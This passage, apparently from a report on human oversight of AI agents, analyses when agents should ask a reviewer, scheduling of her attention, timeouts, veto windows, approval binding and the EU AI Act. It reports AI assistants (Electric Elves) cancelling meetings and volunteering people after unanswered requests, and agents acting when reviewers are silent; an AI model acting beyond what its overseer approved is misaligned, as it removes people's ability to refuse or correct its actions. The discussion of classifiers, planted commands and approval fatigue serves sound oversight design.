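chance of success × (answer cost + delay cost / availability) > search cost

The expected cost of waiting for her is the delay cost divided by her availability, so a successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 units. The agent should search as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, and it should stop after five failures.

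Before asking, the agent also has to consider the burden a notification puts on the reviewer. A successful search spares her that burden only if it finishes before the agent asks.

| Cost of a notification | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

Other work can make it better to ask sooner. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a notification costs 1, the other costs are as before, and a single search settles whether the information is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is. The expected total costs, calculated from their formulas, are:

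| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search only if she is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent without other work should search the records first. If it has one unit of work, it should ask the reviewer at once, because it can do the work while she answers, whereas searching would delay the work by a period. The chance that she has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%. With these costs, the extra work changes the best choice only if the records have between a 42% and a 52.5% chance of containing the information. But when Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the cases they tried.

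### What withdrawal changes

The second column of that table assumes the agent can withdraw its request, since it keeps searching after it asks. If it had to stop searching when it asked, asking immediately would cost 4.00 and searching first would cost 3.60, so the agent with one unit of work would search first. Allowing withdrawal lowers the cost to 3.55 but gives the reviewer more to do.

| Expected cost | Without withdrawal: search first | With withdrawal: ask at once |
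|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Searches | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Notifications | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The total falls by just over 1%, but the burden on the reviewer rises by 75%. The work finishes sooner because the agents take more of her attention. This is an improvement only if the figures for what her attention is worth are accurate. If a notification counted as 1.2 instead of 1, searching first would again be better, with a total of 3.70 compared with 3.75.

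Wang and colleagues chose this example to show that the effect is possible. With repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the total cost in every case they tried, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average depending on the setting, and it raised the number of answers in only 19% to 40% of cases. This is a good argument for letting agents withdraw questions. Wang and colleagues also conclude that nobody should judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. That is reasonable, but a company should still track how much time its reviewers spend on agents, because that time can rise even when the total cost falls.

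### Which question to answer first

A simple way to order waiting questions is to give each one a score based on its own task, such as its delay cost, and answer the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always right. Their example has three questions:

| Question | Delay cost per period | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
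| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The reviewer is available in every period, the agents have no other work, and one search settles whether the information is there. Searching, notifying and answering cost very little. The expected total cost depends on which question she answers first:

| Waiting questions | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

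If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first. B's agent will probably have to wait another period for her, but that loses only 1 unit. If she answered B first, there would be a 25% chance that A's search failed and A had to wait, for a loss of 4 units.

Adding C reverses the order. If she answers A first, B's search will probably fail and B will still need her, so C has to wait until the third period. If she answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer, and she can answer C in the second period. A and B are the same with or without C, so a score calculated from each task alone can't rank A above B without C and below B with it.

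But such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated 4,000 random sets of three tasks and kept the 3,942 in which the order of the first two clearly mattered. A third task reversed that order in 80 of them (2%), and the reversal changed the best question to answer first in only 32 (0.8%). So a score can be a good guide even though it is sometimes wrong.

Ranking questions by a score is exactly right in one common situation, when no search can help and the agents have no other work. The reviewer should then answer the questions in order of how much harm a delay would cause, starting with the most harmful. This applies to most blocking permission requests, because an agent can't find permission in its records unless a standing rule already covers the action.

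In the model, every answer takes the same time. If some take longer, the standard scheduling rule is to rank requests by their loss per minute of delay divided by their answering time, highest first. Suppose one request takes 10 minutes to answer and loses 5 units per minute until it is answered, while another takes 1 minute and loses 1 unit per minute. Their scores are 0.5 and 1, so the short request goes first. The total loss is 56 units, compared with 61 in the other order.

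A reviewer who ranks requests only by how much harm a delay would do can choose the wrong order if some agents still have other work. If the agent on an urgent task can work for another three periods, that task loses nothing when the reviewer first answers a less urgent question from an agent that has already stopped.

### A price for shared attention

A program could find the best plan by considering every combination of searches, questions and answers, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It first calculates the lowest possible cost of each task as if it had the reviewer to itself, and then the lowest cost of each pair that shares her. The difference is the price of sharing:

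price for a pair = cost of both sharing one reviewer − cost of each having its own reviewer

The estimated cost of the whole set is the sum of the separate costs and the prices of all pairs. In each period, the program chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. It then observes what happens and chooses again.

When two agents are blocked on questions that only the reviewer can answer, sharing her adds an average loss equal to the smaller of the two agents' losses per period of delay, divided by the fraction of the time she is available. Suppose the agents lose 4 and 1 per period and she is available half the time. She answers the less urgent question second, so it waits two extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 2.

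These prices make agents consider each other when deciding whether to search. Suppose a search costs 1.5 and has a 24% chance of success, an answer costs 0.5, delay costs 1 per period, and the reviewer is available in a quarter of all periods. For a single blocked agent, finding the information saves the cost of an answer and an expected wait of four periods, or 0.5 + 1/0.25 = 4.5 units. The search is worth 0.24 × 4.5 = 1.08, which is less than it costs. If another blocked agent also needs the reviewer, finding the information spares that agent an expected wait of four periods too. The search is now worth 0.24 × 8.5 = 2.04, so the agent should search. A fixed interruption budget would not adjust for the number of other agents waiting.

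The estimate is exact if at most two questions are still open. In the example with A, B and C, at most two remain after one answer, and the policy correctly chooses B. When no search can still succeed, Wang and colleagues prove that the policy stays within twice the optimum. In 180 such test cases, it was optimal in 175 and never more than 6% above the optimum. They have no general guarantee for cases in which searching can still help. Their method for checking individual cases takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

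### How well the pairwise policy performs

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with simpler ones in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, where they could also calculate the optimum.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| Same method without the prices for pairs | 1.24% | 1.1% |
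| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

Most of the 18% to 31% savings over the three common rules don't come from coordination. A program that weighs searching, asking and working for each task separately gets within 1.24% of the optimum on average (second row). This simpler method may be enough for someone with three or four agents, although its worst result was 21% above the optimum, compared with 1.87% for the pairwise policy.

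Coordination becomes more valuable as more agents share the reviewer. In simulations, the prices for pairs saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. A decision for 48 tasks took 44 milliseconds on a personal computer, so computing time is not an obstacle.

The rule of always asking was 6.3% above the optimum when the reviewer was always available, but 60.1% above it when she was available a quarter of the time. If she usually answers within a minute or two, a company has little to gain from a complicated scheduler.

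Wang and colleagues also had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks in sets of four. The agents extracted prices from quotations, calculated costs and searched documents for the latest acceptable delivery time. When the reviewer was rarely available and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2% less on average than the method without prices for pairs. It averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions per set, whereas the other method asked all four questions and never searched.

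That average comes from only ten sets, and their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points. It is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts, but the reviewer was a script that always gave the right answer and was available at random, as the model assumes. The agents also made no mistakes. The experiment shows that real agents can follow the policy, but not how it would work with a human reviewer.

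### What the model leaves out

Wang and colleagues' model assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct. In practice, an agent may find an outdated delivery limit and choose the wrong supplier. In the example with the 24% chance of success, the search was worthwhile because finding the information saved 8.5 units. If each wrong result later caused 20 units of rework, the search would be worthwhile only when fewer than about 11% of results were wrong. Agents with unreliable records should therefore ask sooner. The reviewer can be wrong too, which makes asking less valuable. The model also leaves out the option of guessing and redoing the work if necessary, which is often the best choice when the guess is probably right and easy to correct.

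The program also needs estimates of how likely each search is to succeed and how often the reviewer is available. Wang and colleagues tested wrong estimates in 144 cases with four tasks. The policy's average cost stayed within 0.74% of the optimum, but in the worst case it was 10.3% above it. The worst case occurred when the program underestimated her availability by 20 percentage points, for example by assuming 30% when the true figure was 50%. With this error, the method without prices for pairs did better on average. A program that underestimates her availability overvalues her attention and makes agents search for answers she could have given quickly. It could learn her availability from past response times, but it should start with an estimate that avoids overstating how scarce she is.

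Wang and colleagues assume that the reviewer's twentieth answer has the same cost to her as the first and is just as good. If her scrutiny declines, as the lower catch rates later in Anthropic's sessions suggest it might, each answer also makes later ones less reliable. The program should then raise the cost of an answer as the day goes on, which would make agents search more. In the withdrawal example, raising the cost from 1 to just above 1.2 is enough to make searching first the better choice again.

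The model also ignores the time it takes to switch between tasks. Suppose the sales-report and checkout agents each have two questions, and the engineer needs 3 minutes to recall a project whenever she switches to it. If she alternates between them because of small differences in urgency, she spends 12 minutes recalling projects. If she answers both sales questions first, she spends 6. The first checkout question then waits 2 minutes longer, which loses only 0.2 minutes at the rate used in the running example. A scheduler should therefore usually keep an agent's questions together unless another request is much more urgent.

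How much time reviewers lose when switching between agents remains uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell could record when an operator selected an aircraft, but not when the operator had understood its situation. A company could roughly estimate this time by comparing how long reviewers take to answer the first and second questions from the same agent, provided the questions are similarly difficult.

Each task in the model lacks only one piece of information, so an answer never leads the same agent to ask another question. The model also assumes a fixed set of tasks. If new agents keep arriving, the reviewer's time is more valuable than it appears from the current queue, because a question that looks harmless now may delay an urgent one that arrives a few minutes later.

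The assumption about availability is probably the least realistic. In the model, the reviewer's chance of being available is the same in every period, whether or not she was available in the one before. Real people answer several questions in one sitting and then go to a meeting. Suppose each period lasts five minutes and the engineer alternates between an hour at her desk and an hour away. She is available half the time, so under the model an agent that finds her away would wait an average of 10 minutes, but the actual average is 30 minutes.

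This changes the decision to search only slightly. In the first example, a successful search would save 7 units instead of 3, and the agent should give up after six failures instead of five. The timing of questions matters more. If an agent spends the last five minutes of the engineer's hour at the desk on a search that fails, it has to wait another hour to ask. It should send its question before she leaves and continue searching while she is away. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that agents have their questions ready when a session begins. Agents can search beforehand and save the questions they couldn't resolve, so the engineer gets them all at once.

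## What happens when the reviewer does not answer

Even if an agent has its question ready when the engineer sits down, she may leave before reading it. Suppose the agent that moves customer records finishes copying them at 5 p.m. on Friday and asks whether it may delete the old database. The engineer has gone home and doesn't open the request until 9 a.m. on Monday. Somebody has to decide in advance what the agent does for those 64 hours, and whether a yes on Monday still authorises the deletion it proposed on Friday.

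### Pausing and resuming

Asynchronous approval lets the reviewer answer at a time of her choosing while the system keeps the agent's state in storage. It takes seven steps:

1. The system saves the agent's state, including the exact action the agent wants to take. In the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), this covers the tool's name, its parameters, the records they refer to and an assessment of the risk.
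2. It records the request with an identifier, a time limit and the people who may answer.
3. It notifies the reviewer.
4. It releases the computing resources the agent was using.
5. When an answer arrives, it uses the identifier to find the waiting task.
6. It checks that the answer still applies.
7. It loads the saved state and the agent continues. If the reviewer refused, the agent receives her reasons instead.

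AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that the system store the agent's reasoning, the proposed action and its possible consequences before it notifies the reviewer. This material is often too long for a message, and the reviewer may not have access to the agent's own application. Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* describes agent software that also gives the reviewer a procedure for undoing the action, or a warning that it is irreversible, and keeps a record of all the information it showed her in the request.

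Resuming is harder if the agent was partway through a program it had written. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system that reruns the program from the beginning but takes the results of completed steps from a log. Without the log, an agent that had emailed a customer before pausing would email them again.

A long wait can also break software that worked in tests where the reviewer answered quickly. On one AWS service, an agent that stops everything to wait for a reviewer also stops responding to the platform's health checks, and the platform ends the session after 15 minutes. AWS therefore recommends running the wait separately from the code that responds to health checks.

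### When the time limit expires

Silence can mean that the engineer never saw the request, saw it and put it off, or doesn't know the answer. The agent usually can't tell which, so the system needs a fallback that is acceptable in all three cases.

| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Delay costs little, or only this reviewer may decide | Nobody notices that the task has stopped |
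| Refuse | The action is dangerous and the agent can finish without it | Useful work doesn't get done |
| Act | The agent is probably right and a mistake is cheap | The agent does something the reviewer would have stopped |
| Ask someone else | Another person has the authority and the knowledge | The second reviewer lacks context, or the two disagree |
| Do other work | The agent has work that doesn't depend on the answer | The work runs out |
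| Take a provisional step | Part of the action is easy to reverse | People start to rely on the provisional result |

Asking a second person helps most when the two are rarely away at the same time. If the engineer and a colleague each have an 80% chance of answering within four hours, and their absences are unrelated, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them answers in that time. The chance is lower on a public holiday, when both are probably away. The system should withdraw the request from the engineer once her colleague has answered, or the agent may receive both a yes and a no.

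The agent could provisionally disconnect the old database and keep its files for thirty days. If a forgotten program still uses the database, somebody can reconnect it in minutes. But the program will fail until then, so even this step is safe only if a short failure does little harm.

### Acting compared with holding

The choice between acting and refusing depends on how likely the agent is to be right and what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the action is right, B the benefit if it is, L the loss if it is wrong and C the cost of holding. Acting is worth p × B − (1 − p) × L on average, and holding is worth −C. The agent should therefore act only if

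p > (L − C) / (B + L)

Suppose a correct deletion saves the engineer 10 minutes, a wrong one takes 500 minutes to repair, and keeping the database takes up 4 minutes. Deleting is then better than keeping the database only if the probability that deletion is correct is above (500 − 4) / (10 + 500), or about 97%. If disconnecting the database saves the same 10 minutes but a mistake loses only 5, the threshold falls to 1/15, or about 7%.

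This formula assumes that if the agent holds, the deletion never happens. If the engineer will answer correctly on Monday and the deletion is just as useful then, the only disadvantage of holding is the cost of waiting. The agent should then act early only if p is above 1 − C/L, which is 99.2%.

To show with 95% confidence that its accuracy exceeds the 97% threshold, an agent would need to make about 110 similar decisions in a row without a mistake. For a 99.2% threshold, it would need about 370. Being right also doesn't give an agent authority it lacks, so for a permission request, the formula can only help the engineer decide beforehand whether her silence should count as a yes.

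### Planned sequences of asking and deciding

A system can also do several of these things in turn. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) developed this idea in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* after simpler rules had failed in their office. They had built Electric Elves, which gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant. The assistants rescheduled meetings when somebody was late, volunteered people for presentations and ordered lunch.

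The first version learned from each user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask. Once an assistant had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues wasted their time at a meeting because an absent person had not told her assistant whether she was coming.

The researchers then gave users five minutes to reply, after which the assistant decided for itself. This worked better until they ran the system around the clock. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned did not account for the inconvenience to everyone else.

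Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that either hand the decision to somebody or change the deadline. They write H(5)A for asking the human, waiting up to five minutes and then letting the agent decide. D stands for a delay, such as moving the meeting back, so HDHA means asking the human, delaying, asking again and then letting the agent decide.

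If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, the expected value of asking until time T and then deciding is

value of H(T)A = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + g(T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

Here P(t) is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t, and g(T) is the probability that none has arrived by T. Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of waiting until t. The integral covers answers that arrive by T, and the other term covers the case where none does.

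The agent should make the decision itself once the expected loss from waiting longer outweighs the advantage of having a human decide. As with the limits on deferral, a time limit is useful when waiting becomes more harmful or an answer becomes less likely.

A delay is worthwhile if it gives the person a good chance to reply. Suppose the database switchover is due at 10 p.m. and the engineer has a 50% chance of answering by then. If she doesn't, the agent's own decision loses 50 minutes on average, so asking and then deciding loses 0.5 × 50 = 25 minutes. Postponing the switchover by a day loses 15 minutes but gives her a 90% chance of answering in the extra time. Asking, postponing, asking again and then deciding (the sequence HDHA) therefore loses only 0.5 × (15 + 0.1 × 50) = 10 minutes. If that 90% chance were 20%, the sequence would lose 27.5 minutes, so the agent should not postpone.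 Scerri and colleagues similarly find that a delay helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high, since someone who replies quickly doesn't need extra time.

They estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. Their model gave these values for different strategies, where higher is better:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, delay, then decide |
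|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and then waiting forever scored far below zero in all three cases. No strategy was best in all of them, so a fixed five-minute limit could work for one meeting and fail badly for another.

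The final system calculated a strategy for each situation and effectively ruled out a fourth delay of the same meeting. Users could add restrictions, and some barred their assistants from moving meetings into lunchtime. Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own.

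Scerri and colleagues report that the assistants never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. That is encouraging, but the developers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early so that the software would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

### Approval and veto windows

A veto window is a fixed period in which a person can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. It is usually distinguished from prior approval using Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves, which drone researchers call management by consent. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time, which they call management by exception.

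If the engineer does not answer, an agent with a veto window goes ahead, while an agent that needs her approval waits. Suppose she has a 60% chance of looking at a notice before the window closes, and she recognises half of the wrong actions she sees. The veto window stops 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the wrong actions and lets 70% through. Requiring approval lets only 50% through, because she looks at every action before it runs, but 40% of the harmless actions are still waiting when the window would have closed.

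Her silence is also weak evidence that the action is right. Suppose the agent was 95% sure beforehand, and she never vetoes a correct action but stays silent on 70% of wrong ones. Her silence then raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.7), or 96.4%, which is still below the 97% threshold for deleting the database. If the system knew that she had opened the notice and not objected, the probability would be 97.4%, just above the threshold. A system with a veto window should therefore at least record whether anybody saw the notice.

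Experiments with simulated drones give some support to prior approval. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, summarise two studies by Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised up to four drones. Management by consent had significant advantages over manual control. It also produced better performance and situation awareness than management by exception in the first study, but there was no difference in the second. Cummings and Mitchell object that in both studies one level of automation applied to the whole job, although flying, navigating and firing weapons could each have a different level. This makes it hard to tell which part of the automation helped.

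In the experiment described earlier, the three people whose software fired weapons unless they objected within 30 seconds showed signs of automation bias, a tendency to accept what software proposes without checking it. No version of the software prepared an action and then waited for consent, so the experiment doesn't directly compare consent with a veto.

The operators were also watching their screens. A 30-second window gives little protection to an engineer who is writing code, and none if she is asleep. To be useful to her, a veto window would have to include at least one time when she is likely to check her requests.

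### Time limits in agent software

Current agent software mostly leaves the time limit and the fallback to developers.

| Product | Time limit | What happens after silence |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Step Functions | Set by the developer | The process moves to a step the developer has specified, such as alerting another reviewer or blocking the action |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Left to the application that shows the question | The application has to handle it |
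| Cloudflare Workflows | Set by the developer, with 7 days in the example | The example code reports the problem and raises an error |
| Genkit | None specified | The agent's turn stays paused until the application resumes it |

AWS Step Functions, which runs multi-step processes, issues a token when it pauses and continues when the approval application returns the token with a decision. If the reviewer does not answer, AWS recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the action.

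Cloudflare can keep a request open for months or longer without running the agent. Its example code schedules a reminder after 4 hours and a referral to a manager after 24, but both steps only write a message to a log, so a developer has to add the code that contacts anyone. Cloudflare offers no evidence that these example times suit real teams.

Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes how a tool in Google's agent framework can pause and ask for approval or missing information. The application then sends back an answer or restarts the tool. If the developer adds no time limit, an unanswered request can leave a task unfinished indefinitely.

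In all four products, the action waits unless a developer has programmed something else. That is a sensible default for deletions and payments, but a poor one for restarting a failed payment server, where the delay causes harm. Time limits should also account for working hours. A 24-hour limit on the engineer's Friday request would expire on Saturday afternoon, before she had any reason to look at it.

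### Tying an answer to one proposal

An approval has to identify which version of the proposal the reviewer approved, because the agent may change the proposal while it waits. Suppose an agent asks an engineer for permission to delete an old database, then adds the database's backups to the request over the weekend. If she says yes on Monday and her answer refers only to "the deletion request", it could authorise either version.

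*The Decision Packet* uses a digest, a short code that ties each answer to one version of a package, to prevent the answer from being applied to a different version. The digest covers the whole package, so changing one row of fifteen also invalidates the answers to the other fourteen. This is safe, but the engineer could need a second session.

Binding each action separately avoids this. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, define effect binding as a match between the action that runs and the action the person approved:

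digest(action about to run) = digest(action approved)

The system first puts the action into a standard form that includes every argument, so that the same action always produces the same digest. For an email, the standard form would include all the recipients and the full text. The agent's explanation isn't part of the digest. The reviewer's device signs the digest, and the system runs only the action that matches it.

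Each approval also expires at a set time and works only once. If the connection fails just after the engineer approves a payment, the agent can't reuse that approval to pay the supplier twice when it tries again. If she approves deleting a folder today, the agent can't use that approval next month to delete a new folder with the same name.

Kodathala and colleagues cite European payment rules as a precedent. Under those rules, the code a customer uses to confirm a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the recipient, and the customer must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. They used automated proof software to verify the binding and single-use properties of their own design under three stated assumptions. The proof covers what the approval authorises, but it can't show that the person made a good decision.

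Genkit applies a simpler check when an application resumes a paused agent. An answer must match the name and reference of a request in the session's history, and a restarted tool must have exactly the same input as before.

An approval should also be limited to the kind of decision the person made. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires each approval record to include the type of decision, the approver's role, the fixed version, its digest and the time. For example, an accountant who confirms that a report's formulas are right has not agreed to send it to a customer.

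### When the facts have changed

Binding doesn't detect a change in the facts behind a proposal, such as a colleague connecting a program to the old database on Saturday.

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, divide the age of a fact into the time between checking it and deciding, and the time between deciding and acting. If the fact changes at a constant rate λ, then

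chance that it still holds = e^(−λ × time from check to decision) × e^(−λ × time from decision to action)

Suppose programs start using the old database once every ten days on average. The agent checks at 5 p.m. on Friday, the engineer approves the deletion at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the agent carries it out at 10 p.m. that night. The database then has a 73% chance of still being unused. If the agent checks again just before she reads the request, the chance rises to 95%. Only another check at 10 p.m. can remove most of the remaining risk.

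The system can do this automatically if it stores the facts an approval depends on. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) proposes a decision record with an expiry time and a digest of the inputs, so that software can detect when an input has changed. For the database, one input could be the list of programs connected to it. If a new program appears on the list, the agent has to ask again.

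Some relevant changes are harder to specify in advance. Merimi and colleagues had language models make fictional choices, such as a restaurant for that evening, and then gave them news that might affect those choices. In one case, the news reported a power cut at a substation but didn't name the restaurant that the substation supplied. Half of the decisions in a set of 128 needed to change. When the models received exactly the news related to each decision, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 99.2% right, Qwen3-235B 70.3% and Ministral 8B 59.4%. The two weaker models abandoned every decision for which the reported problem would end before the planned activity began.

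These were the models' own decisions in an artificial test, so the percentages don't transfer directly to human approvals. But they suggest that an agent asked to judge whether the engineer's approval still applies might send her many needless repeat requests, especially if it runs on a weaker model.

Merimi and colleagues also tested watch conditions, which are descriptions of events that would invalidate a decision. The model writes them when it makes the decision. For the deletion, these might be a new connection to the old database or a request from the auditors for old records. In the 128 decisions, watch conditions directed 92% of the decisive news to the right decision, along with 20 misleading items. A search based on all the background information found all the decisive news but also delivered 89 misleading items. An agent could save watch conditions with its request and check them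 before acting on a late answer.

If these checks are too strict, harmless changes will cancel valid approvals. A digest that included the time of the last automatic backup would change every night, although the backup does not affect whether the engineer wants to delete the database. If a harmless change has a 30% chance of cancelling each approval before the agent can use it, she has to answer the same request about 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4 times on average, and each repeat may interrupt her again. It would be better to check only facts that could change her answer.

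## Whether the reviewer stays in control

A person controls an agent's decision only if she can learn of it before it becomes irreversible, understand it, refuse it, and have her refusal take effect. If the engineer is asleep when a time limit expires and the agent deletes the old database, she has no say in the deletion, even if the log shows a request, a deadline and a named reviewer.

Failing any one of these four tests is enough to lose control, because the chance that she stops a bad action is a product:

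chance of stopping it = l × u × r × e

Here l is the chance that she learns of the action in time; u, the chance that she then understands it; r, the chance that she then refuses it; and e, the chance that her refusal takes effect. Suppose these are 95%, 50%, 90% and 98%. She would stop 42% of bad actions. Raising u to 80% would increase that share to 67%, while raising the other three to 100% would increase it only to 50%.

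### The four tests applied to scheduling

Deferring a request leaves the reviewer in control as long as the agent waits for her answer before acting. Suppose an agent asks at 2 p.m. whether it may email 500 customers, and a program holds the question until she takes a break at 3. If the agent waits, she can still stop the emails, though they will go out late if she approves them. If the agent sends them at 2:30 because nobody has objected, she finds out too late to stop them.

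The reviewer understands less of what she is deciding if a package of requests shows only how many files the agent wants to delete. She is also less able to refuse a particular request if one answer covers the whole package.

At a checkpoint, the reviewer can reject only the completed steps that the agent can still undo. Suppose the agent copies records in step three, emails customers in step four and stops for a check after step five. She can have the records copied again, but nobody can unsend the emails, so the check should come before step four.

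If the agent waits or refuses the action when the reviewer doesn't answer, she keeps the power to stop it. If the agent goes ahead instead, she loses that power when she hasn't seen the request, as when a veto window opens and closes overnight. But when waiting would do harm, as when a payment server fails at night, she can control the decision only by making it in advance, with a standing rule that lets the agent restart the server.

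The four tests describe what a reviewer can do. A reviewer who approves 200 commands without reading them could have refused each one, so a system can pass all four tests without protecting anyone.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice abnormal behaviour, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. How much oversight is needed depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

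High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, and systems for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. Article 14 would therefore normally apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but not to one that edits a sales report. These duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

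The article covers overseers' ability to understand, to refuse and to make a refusal take effect, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a police list, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

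### Fewer requests or more say

One view is that people are safer with fewer requests, because prompts offer no protection if nobody reads them. Standing rules or automatic review can handle the rest. Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and its classifier stopped far more planted commands than its testers did. Speed is another reason to send fewer requests. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that oversight of systems with several agents could become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

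The opposing view is that automatic review takes the decision away from the person. A classifier built to detect danger would probably let an agent offer a customer a 20% discount, even if the engineer would never have agreed to it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that people who rely on automation lose the skills they need to oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because operators get less practice at handling failures as a system becomes more capable. Some of the recent evidence the paper cites comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is unclear how much skill an engineer would lose by no longer reviewing routine commands.

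Neither side defends a constant stream of prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes approval fatigue, and it recommends well-timed pauses and interfaces that help people regain an overview. The two sides disagree about which decisions software may take over.

Suppose that among 1,000 actions, five are dangerous and five are harmless but unwelcome to the engineer, like the discount. Suppose also that the classifier stops 89% of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's test, and none of the unwelcome ones, that a careful engineer stops 60% of both kinds, about the same share as Yan's participants who reviewed every action, and that a careless engineer stops 14%, like Anthropic's testers.

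| Who reviews | Dangerous actions stopped | Unwelcome actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 4.5 | 0 |
| Careful engineer | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Careless engineer | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The classifier is better than even the careful engineer at preventing damage, but only a person can enforce her own preferences. It therefore makes sense to let software block dangerous actions and to ask the engineer about choices that depend on what she wants. Many of those choices are already visible in a plan.

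### Rules that people write themselves

A standing rule seems to satisfy both sides, because the person makes the decision and software applies it without asking her again. Yan tested this in a preregistered experiment. One group reviewed every action, a second saw only the actions a model referred to them, and a third, of 35 people, set four rules before the simulated day began. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five of the 18 actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

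| | Reviewed every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests for excessive actions approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with their own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After adjustment for differences between the actions, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with automatic review, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time over such a short session.

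Most of the weakness came from rules that left the decision to participants. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most excessive actions reached them as ordinary requests. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. They even approved 24 of 56 actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

Firmer rules would have helped, because both actions that read private information went beyond the user's instructions. A "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything necessary, but only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. By Yan's counts, if everyone had chosen it, the group would have blocked 54% of excessive actions, about as many as the group with automatic review. But the participants could not have known this in advance, and someone who expects to need an exception has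 good reason to choose "ask".

It is unclear why this group approved so many requests. The more permissive participants answered more requests, but this can't explain why the group blocked fewer excessive actions overall, since that total includes everything their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

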